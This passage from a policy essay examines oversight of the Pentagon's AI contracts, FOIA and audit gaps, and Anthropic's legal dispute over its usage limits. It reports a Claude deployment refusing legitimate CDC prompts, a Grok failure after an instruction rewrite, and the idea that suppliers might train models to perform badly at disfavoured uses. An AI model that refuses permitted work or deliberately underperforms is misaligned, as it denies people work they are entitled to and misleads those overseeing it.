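The market for guards in Iraq was narrow. The State Department relied on three companies to protect its diplomats, and when Blackwater lost the work in Baghdad, many of its guards moved to its replacement, Triple Canopy. According to Minow, officials defended giving Halliburton, the largest contractor in Iraq, a logistics contract without competition by saying that no other company was big enough. The contract covered Halliburton's expenses and guaranteed it a profit, so the company had little reason to keep costs down. A government's threat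 to replace a supplier is not very believable when its own officials say no other company can do the job.

Jon Michaels's *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010) raises the possibility that some officials do not want contracts to restore the scrutiny lost through outsourcing. It describes "workarounds", in which officials use contracting to reach policy goals that would be harder or impossible for government staff to pursue. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. An official who uses a company to escape a restriction has no reason to write the same restriction into the contract.

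Michaels's argument seems right about some programmes, and Michael Furlong's intelligence network in Afghanistan may have been one. Many other outsourcing decisions have more ordinary explanations, such as staff ceilings and urgent work, and the officials involved might accept stricter terms if someone drafted them. Dickinson answers the objection by arguing that governments are not monolithic, since contract monitors often want more control and legislators can demand it. Her answer is more convincing for convoy guards than for secret programmes, where few legislators know enough to demand more control.

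### When contract terms have worked

Terms have restored some of the missing scrutiny under these conditions:

- A law or regulation sets the term in advance, so the public does not depend on one official's negotiating skill or goodwill.
- The government owns the contractor's working files and has promised to release them. A right to inspect them helps auditors but not the public.
- Officials with enough time and expertise check the work themselves and do not rely on the company's reports.
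- Someone outside the agency that buys the work, such as a whistleblower, an appeals office or the FBI, can act when the agency does not.
- The penalty costs the company more than it gains by breaking the term, and the agency can keep the work going if it has to replace the company.

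## What is known about the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

As far as outsiders can tell, the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies meet few of those conditions. Officials negotiated most of the terms case by case, and the public saw very little of the text until a news organisation sued.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would build "agentic" tools, in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself, for warfighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not name specific missions.

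### Prototypes and advice

The contract database HigherGov reproduces OpenAI's award notice, which describes a prototype other transaction agreement for a fixed amount. The other three agreements probably take the same form, since all four call for prototypes and share much of their wording. However, DefenseScoop's August 2025 article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* called them indefinite-delivery contracts, under which an agency orders work as needed. The difference matters because indefinite-delivery contracts normally include the government's standard audit clauses.

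*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that all four agreements were to run for two years. The $200 million ceiling is a poor guide to spending. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's entry for OpenAI still showed only about $2 million committed, though the department may be paying OpenAI for later work through other agreements that the entry would not show.

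The Intercept and a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages on the four deals by suing under FOIA. The Intercept published its account on 8 September 2026. Many pages were heavily redacted, but the documents show that the department bought advice as well as software. The companies may receive briefings on military operations and threats, data for testing models on military tasks, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform, join officials in simulated crises, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

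The Pentagon is taking advice on how to adopt AI from companies that sell it AI, and the conflict-of-interest law that binds officials does not cover those companies. Procurement policy allows this as long as officials make the decisions, so the quality of those decisions depends on how well officials can judge the advice.

The agreements also require the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. The stated reason is that the companies know best what is coming and can help the department avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks company forecasts provide little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She prefers independent assessments.

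The department is right to ask the companies, since nobody else knows their unreleased models as well. The danger is that it relies on them alone, as the Department of Energy relied on Rockwell at Rocky Flats. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop how the department had vetted the four models before the awards, but said it would assess their risks during the prototype work.

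Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, thought the answer should have included a plan for testing the models with the companies. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because with them the government could do much more than use the product. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond to the site's questions.

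### Company engineers in military units

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the companies to put their models on classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on certain uses.

OpenAI's amended agreement, dated 27 February, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use its models. The engineers can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each part of the world, and to units in a theatre of war.

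In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI presents its staff as a safeguard and promises that cleared engineers will help the government and cleared safety researchers will stay involved. Those two jobs can conflict, because an engineer who has to make a system useful to a command needs that command's goodwill. An engineer who sees the military misuse the system may also be unable to describe the problem to colleagues who lack security clearances. Neither OpenAI nor The Intercept gives the number of engineers involved.

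The rules on inherently governmental work would let an OpenAI engineer advise a targeting team but not choose targets. This line is hard to draw in practice, because an engineer who adjusts how a model ranks possible targets affects every later decision that relies on the ranking. The engineer also answers to the company, while an officer in the same role would answer to a commander.

The department blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. It was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the comparison may change.

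OpenAI may have already published some of what is in the hidden section. In a post, the company says it runs its models from the cloud, controls the safety systems around them and uses classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a judge might order the department to release some of the section.

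OpenAI also chose which clauses to publish. Its post quotes the terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in early March neither the company nor the government would release the full contract, according to The Intercept (2026). Outsiders could not read the rest of the agreement for six months.

### The disputed clause

One document released in the lawsuit refers to "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT would not help prioritise targets for drone strikes when The Intercept tested it for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A military that plans strikes with a chatbot needs it to refuse less often, but Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal rates" probably means a model with few safeguards or none.

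The clause appears in amendment P00003. The government and OpenAI each signed a separate document on 6 February indicating that the company accepted the amendment. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final contracts, not drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the department needed more time. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. As far as news coverage shows, the department had not released it by early December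 2026.

OpenAI says that the department proposed the wording and removed it after the company rejected it, and that the company never agreed to such language. The Pentagon's spokesman denied only that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the two sides had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Negotiators often exchange several texts under one amendment number, and the signed page could refer to a later text than the one The Intercept received. But neither the company nor the department has published the evidence they hold that would prove it. The 27 February version has the same heading on Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is blacked out. Since the department has already released one definition of the term, it would have some difficulty explaining why the final one must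 stay secret.

Someone could file a new request specifically for drafts of P00003. Under the Supreme Court's *Klamath* ruling, the department could not easily treat a draft it had sent to OpenAI as an internal memo, because OpenAI was negotiating in its own interest. The department might still claim that the draft is classified or commercially confidential.

The lawyer's reversal came soon after a call to OpenAI, which looks bad, but the company may simply have spotted a mistake. If so, the department's staff and lawyer had misidentified the text that governed one of its most closely watched agreements, a record-keeping failure like those GAO found in its review of prototype agreements.

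### What FOIA reached and what it missed

Companies' proposals are shielded from FOIA for five years, but the signed agreements came out under FOIA about 14 months after the department announced the awards. By then, the department had fallen out with one of the four suppliers. It also redacted descriptions of work it had added to the agreements, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

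Such delays matter more for AI than for helicopters, because companies replace their models every few months. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four agencies over a secret government process for reviewing new frontier models. It had asked them to expedite its records request, arguing that the value of the records is "measured in weeks". If an agency takes a year to answer, the records may accurately describe a model that nobody uses any more.

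Other records may never become public because the company keeps them. Under the *Forsham* rule, FOIA covers only records that an agency has obtained. The table applies this rule to the main kinds of document that an AI agreement produces.

| Record | Who probably holds it | Can a FOIA requester get it? | Can the Pentagon's inspector general get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and amendments | Department | Yes, with redactions | Yes, directly |
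| Risk forecasts and performance briefings | Department, if the company leaves a copy | Yes, subject to exemptions | Yes, directly |
| Staff's questions and the model's answers | Department, or the company that runs the platform | Probably, if the department controls them and they are not exempt | Yes, directly or by subpoena |
| The company's own tests of the model | Company | Only if the department has obtained them | By subpoena |
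| Logs of refused or flagged requests | Company, if it runs the safety systems | Only if the department has obtained them | By subpoena |
| History of changes to the model | Company | Only if the department has obtained it | By subpoena |

If the Pentagon had trained the model itself, the last three kinds of record would have been agency records from the start. That would make little difference to the public on classified networks, where secrecy is the main obstacle and the department would withhold most of the records anyway.

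Outsourcing matters more on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work that the department launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available there, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff can use ChatGPT on the portal for planning, policy and logistics documents. If one of those documents contained an invented fact, a reporter could request the document and perhaps the prompts that produced it, but not the company's notes on recent changes to the model.

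In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI rewrote the instructions that guide its answers. The problem was visible because the public was using the chatbot, but if a company made a similar mistake in a military version, only government staff might notice. The rules for military versions can also differ from those for public products. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave, but it has not published the modified versions for its government models, according to the magazine Reason. A policy researcher told the magazine that xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" of Grok's values.

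Without the agreements, though, the companies would owe the government even less. Their risk forecasts, for example, would be private documents. Officials could make more records accessible to the public by also requiring the companies to hand over test results and change histories. The redacted pages may already contain such terms.

### What auditors can see

GAO's access depends on whether a prototype agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. The department announced a value of $200 million for OpenAI's agreement, which would give GAO access, but HigherGov lists a potential value of $1,999,999, which would not. The exceptions for companies new to government auditing might also apply to OpenAI, but they are less likely to apply to Google, which has sold software to federal agencies for years. OpenAI's separate agreement to train staff at Cyber Command, which HigherGov lists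 at $3.5 million, is below the threshold.

GAO's September 2025 review of other transaction agreements did not cover the four AI deals. GAO may have looked at them since then.

The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena a company's documents whatever the agreement provides, but the office's published work on AI has focused on the department itself. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the AI office, which later made the four awards, had fallen behind on some of its work. Robert Storch, then the inspector general, announced the finding two months before he was dismissed.

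In June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General began its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), which checks whether officials acted on the AI recommendations in that 2024 report and several others, two of them classified. The memo does not mention the four companies, and the reviewers plan to work at government offices. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) also announced an audit, ordered by Congress, of Cyber Command's purchasing. That audit could cover the training agreement with OpenAI, but the announcement does not mention the company.

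Auditors have examined the Pentagon more than the AI companies it hires. That is a reasonable place to begin, since most of the contracting failures in Iraq came from poor supervision. But auditors cannot tell from the Pentagon's files whether a company found a problem in its private tests and never reported it.

A subpoena also cannot recover a log that the company has already deleted. In October 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing on the military's AI contracts and its rules for keeping documents (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). As members of the minority party, they could not issue a subpoena. Earlier that month, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate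 bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If those requirements covered test results and model changes, FOIA requesters and GAO could seek the reports from the department.

### Models inside another company's platform

The armed forces also get AI models outside the four agreements. When the CDAO announced the agreements, it listed other platforms with models already built in, including an Army system that runs on Ask Sage's software and the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project to search drone and satellite footage with AI. Military leaders say the project has greatly shortened the time needed to find and strike targets, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cautions that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

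When the Pentagon gets an AI model through a platform company, its contract is with that company, which has a separate contract with the AI developer. The Pentagon may never receive that second contract, and in that case FOIA does not cover it. A reporter who requested all the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic could receive every one and find no mention of Claude's role in Maven.

The model can also change without public notice. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of defence research, told reporters that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier. He added that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anyone investigating a bad strike would therefore need to know which model was running that day as well as which platform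 the military used.

Even the company that makes an AI model may not know how the military has used it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, when a journalist asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer suggests that Congress would learn little about particular strikes by questioning AI companies alone, though it does not show that an AI model contributed to this one.

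Officials can also hide the platform contracts. Jack Poulson reported that the Pentagon had deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Project Maven contract with the staffing company ECS Federal. According to his article *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, a defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Because the records were removed for secrecy, moving the work onto standard contracts would not have kept them public.

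Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. A platform that can run several helps accountability by making it easier to drop a supplier that performs badly. The government lacked that option at Los Alamos. But the platform itself may be much harder to replace once thousands of people depend on it.

If the checkpoint software in the earlier example had been a frontier model inside such a platform, the platform company might have held the record of what the soldiers saw, and the AI company the history of changes to the model. When the software flagged the wrong car, each company could have blamed the other or the officer who set the threshold. The department could prevent much of this by requiring the platform company to record which model and version produced each answer and send those records to the programme office every month.

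## Who decides how the military may use a supplied AI model

A guard company can turn down a job or withdraw its guards. An AI company can also shape in advance what its product will do, and it may keep some control after delivery. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, run filters that block them, or write limits on use into the contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude that refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody seems to have meant any harm. Until then, however, choices the company's staff had made about a general product limited what public health officials could do with it.

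If the Pentagon trained its own models, officials would set limits on how the military could use them and might have to explain those limits to an inspector general or a congressional committee. A company's engineers have no such duty unless the agreement creates one, which leaves an accountability gap. But a company can also refuse military uses that officials want, which a government laboratory would seldom do, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed the value of that restraint.

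### The demand for "any lawful use"

Much of the documented history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had raised no security objection to these limits, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review.

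In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand for "any lawful use" of AI models into general policy. His AI strategy memo gave officials 180 days to put that language into every contract for AI services. It also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Contract terms tend to work best when a rule fixes them in advance. The memo did this, but its rule freed the military from limits instead of placing any on the supplier.

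Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of defence research. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

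Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

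Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

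Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. It described Claude as a black box that a hostile company could alter during military operations. It also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

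### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law, Section 3252 of the U.S. Code's defence title, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, does not require an adversary, and only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it.

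Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, or see what the military typed into it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose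 workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In his view, the lack of a remote off-switch did not help Anthropic, because the company's training shapes each new version of Claude and the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever. Katsas also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy.

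Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict more over why the government acted than over the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law. The sequence of events partly supports both courts on motive. Hegseth had tied the penalty to the contract term before the deadline passed, as Katsas's account suggests. But a supplier that rejects a term normally just loses the sale. Telling every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence, looks much more like punishment.

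On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As far as news coverage shows, the court had not decided by early December 2026, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force. Lin had set aside the other designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported after her ruling that the government was expected to appeal.

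### A ban and a promise to follow the law

Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid two uses even if the law allowed them. OpenAI accepted any lawful use and defined its limits by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment on 2 March after protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google. It says that, consistent with applicable laws, nobody may "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans within the United States. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services.

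Tillipman doubts that these words restrict the government much. When a limit refers to the law, whoever applies the law decides what the limit means, and in a secret programme that is the government. The word "intentionally" may also leave the most likely cases outside the limit. For example, an analyst might ask a model to map a foreign agent's contacts and receive profiles of fifty Americans without having set out to monitor them.

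OpenAI says its agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would not expand what the Pentagon may do. That would be an advantage over a promise simply to obey the law, but only if the unpublished parts of the agreement support OpenAI's claim and both sides interpret those laws the same way.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
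|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Uses that current law and policy forbid; intentional domestic surveillance |
| Who interprets the limit at the time | The department, though the contract's own words would bind it | The department, which also interprets the law and writes the policy |
| What the company can see | Nothing the military types into a deployed model | Possibly some use, through monitoring in the cloud |
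| What the company can block | Only what it trained the model to refuse | Possibly requests that its filters catch |

Lin found that Anthropic could neither detect nor stop a breach of its ban, although commentators often describe that ban as enforceable and OpenAI's limits as unenforceable. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but says it keeps more technical control, since it runs its models from the cloud and can update the filters around them. To enforce a ban, a supplier would need both explicit wording and technical control, and neither company seems to have had both.

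OpenAI's filters could also conflict with its contract, which promises to allow any lawful use. The published terms do not settle whether OpenAI would have to remove a filter that blocks something lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests that he would want it removed. Altman told employees he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government's acceptance of the filters would then depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors, and Altman expected at least one of them, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

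### Why a remedy comes too late

Tillipman argues more broadly that the United States has begun to regulate military AI by contract, and that contracts are the wrong tool for this. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, while a statute binds everyone until Congress changes it after a debate that the public can follow. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their contract in a few days, then revised it under public pressure, partly through posts on social media.

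If an AI company with a standard procurement contract learns that the military is using its model in a way the contract forbids, it usually has to keep supplying the model while it pursues a claim. If it wins, perhaps years later, it usually gets money. Under an other transaction agreement, the company has a claims procedure only if the parties wrote one in. If the military reaches the model through another company's platform, the limits on its use may be in a commercial contract that the Pentagon is not a party to.

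The company could terminate the agreement, but only after a forbidden use had happened, and doing so would also end every legitimate use. It might also be unable to leave. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Damages would also go to the AI company instead of the people under surveillance, because those people did not sign the contract. In her defence of governing by contract, Freeman conceded the general problem that the people a contract affects may be unable to enforce it.

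But public law is often slow too. Courts can take years to rule on a surveillance programme, and people who never learn that the government watched them cannot challenge it. Tillipman accepts that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes apply whatever a contract's terms. Her case best supports the claim that contracts cannot replace such laws, since a court can order officials to stop breaking a law, and the law binds xAI as much as OpenAI. She still thinks OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a filter can act before harm occurs.

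### Who should decide

Officials argue that voters elected the president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Michael said after the dispute that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". He also told the California court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

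Thayer (2026), a lawyer who takes the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses. At the July hearing that Parloff (2026) covered in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government made the related argument that undisclosed limits based on a company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians.

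This is a strong argument against hidden limits and against exceptions that require a phone call. It is weaker against two bans that the department knew about and could avoid by buying from another supplier, as it did within hours. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the bans would have restricted the military little. Officials could still reasonably object that terms like "mass surveillance" are vague and that a supplier should not define them.

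Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but he argued that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks the product cannot serve safely. The law already expects something similar from manufacturers, since under *Boyle* a supplier loses its protection from lawsuits if it hides a known danger. This supports Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons, because the company knows more than the department about how Claude can fail.

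Surveillance is a harder case. Anthropic had a technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, but a company has no better claim than any citizen to decide that question.

### A refusal that answers to no voter

When Anthropic refused, the state was checked by people whom voters cannot remove. Those people answer to investors, customers, employees and, if they break the law, courts. These groups can put pressure on a company, as OpenAI's hurried amendment showed, but some of them live outside the United States and all of them depend on publicity, which classified work seldom gets. They may also reward a company for reasons that have little to do with the public interest. A boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to first place in Apple's App Store.

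A company's power to refuse military uses of its model could also block something most Americans want. For example, a company could decline to support a lawful mission to stop a massacre because its investors did business with the government carrying it out. People who welcome refusals only when they agree with the company's reasons are relying on its values more than on a system of accountability.

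Officials inside government also refuse, and they have better ways to make their objections effective. When the Navy's top lawyer objected to harsh interrogation at Guantánamo, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld withdrew his approval within weeks. Congress could question that lawyer, who had no product to sell. Goodwin and Salem (2026) worry in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that replacing career staff with purchased AI removes people who could recognise unlawful orders and resist them.

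A supplier's refusal also has little effect if competitors are willing to supply the military instead. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon only to the extent that the military already depended on Claude. According to Michael, the Maven targeting platform has since stopped using Claude, but in October Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

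Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did more for accountability than three other companies' acceptance, because it made the disagreement public. Because Anthropic sued, the court obtained the emails, Michael's memo and a dated account of the negotiations. For the three companies that agreed, the public has only redacted contracts. If the military had built its own model, an engineer with the same objections could have complained to an inspector general, but would probably not have started a public argument about autonomous weapons.

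The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives future suppliers a reason to keep safety concerns to themselves. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling puts ordinary licensing terms at risk. The CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point in dissent. A company that doubts its model is safe for some military use may now prefer to say nothing, or to train the model to perform badly at that use, rather than put a limit in the contract. Either would be worse for accountability than an open refusal.

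### Responsibility for strikes in Iran

The military has confirmed that it used AI in the Iran war and maintains that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, it is clear who is politically responsible for the strikes. In February, Trump and Hegseth insisted that no company would have a say in how the military fights. That would make it hard for them to blame a supplier for a bad strike, as officials could try to blame CACI after Abu Ghraib.

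Amodei admitted that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. This fits Lin's finding that the company cannot see the military's prompts, an arrangement Anthropic had agreed to. Officials have good reason for the arrangement, since they would hardly want a supplier watching them choose targets. But it also left Anthropic unable to tell whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's two prohibitions.

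The department would have to say whether a model proposed the target, who checked it and how long the check took. A human approval may not mean much without those details. Goodwin and Salem note research showing that people tend to trust a machine's recommendation over human judgement, even when they know the machine may be wrong. An officer who approves a proposed target in seconds is like the branch chief who signs the missile analyst's assessment after a glance. A senior official's decision about how many targets to strike each day, and how much time to allow for checking each one, may then matter more than the officer's approval. Voters could fairly judge a secretary of defence on that decision if they knew about it.

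Secrecy explains most of what the public does not know here, and it would apply equally to a model built by the Army. Outsourcing makes it harder even for people with clearances to get a full account, because Anthropic knows how the model was trained, Palantir runs the platform, and the department knows what it bombed. A committee investigating the strike on the children would have to question all three, but if the government had built the system, the committee could get the full account from one department.

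### What Congress has done

Congress has influenced this dispute more through laws it wrote for other purposes than through anything it has done about AI. It wrote both supply-chain statutes out of concern about sabotage and spying. The older one requires the secretary to notify congressional committees of a designation. Hegseth did so, but he did not describe in his letters which less drastic measures the department had considered.

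Goodwin and Salem want Congress to decide how the military may use a supplied AI model. They are troubled that Anthropic's resolve, rather than a law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. Congress could bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it does not use purchased AI for either purpose. They cite as precedent Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act, which restricts government purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies turned that law into detailed procurement rules through a process that allows public comment.

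Certification looks more workable than a ban on supplying the capability, because a general model that can summarise ten thousand intercepted messages from foreigners can do the same with messages from Americans. But the department would be certifying its own conduct, so an inspector general would have to check the certificate against records of actual use, many of which may be on a company's platform.

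Congress had passed neither measure when Goodwin and Salem wrote in July, and apparently still had not by early December. The bipartisan Senate bill introduced in October would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon. This could help officials supervise the companies, but it would not determine what the military may do with their models. The annual defence bill, which Congress had not settled by mid-September, could include a rule on military use.

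The executive branch has moved faster and in the opposite direction. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed its own "any lawful" purpose requirement. According to Tillipman, the draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's discretionary policies. If it takes effect, a company that wanted to keep limits like Anthropic's could lose its civilian government customers as well as the Pentagon.

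## Partial nationalization arranged through procurement

Partial nationalization is state control over a private company's key decisions without full ownership. For a frontier AI company, those decisions include when to train a model, what it will refuse to do, who may use it and when to release it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to dictate what the company's product would do without owning any of the company.

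In a partial nationalization, officials make decisions that one company's owners would otherwise make, while private investors keep most of the shares and most of the risk. Under full public ownership, by contrast, the state appoints the managers and bears the losses. An ordinary purchase gives the government control only over what it bought. Regulation also limits companies' decisions, but usually through published rules that apply to every company in the same position and that a court can review.

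Real cases are often hard to classify. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because the government ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. The order to Anthropic resembles regulation, although it targeted one company. The request to OpenAI is more ambiguous because OpenAI sold to the government and was discussing giving it shares, so it had reasons to agree besides any legal duty.

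### The means of control

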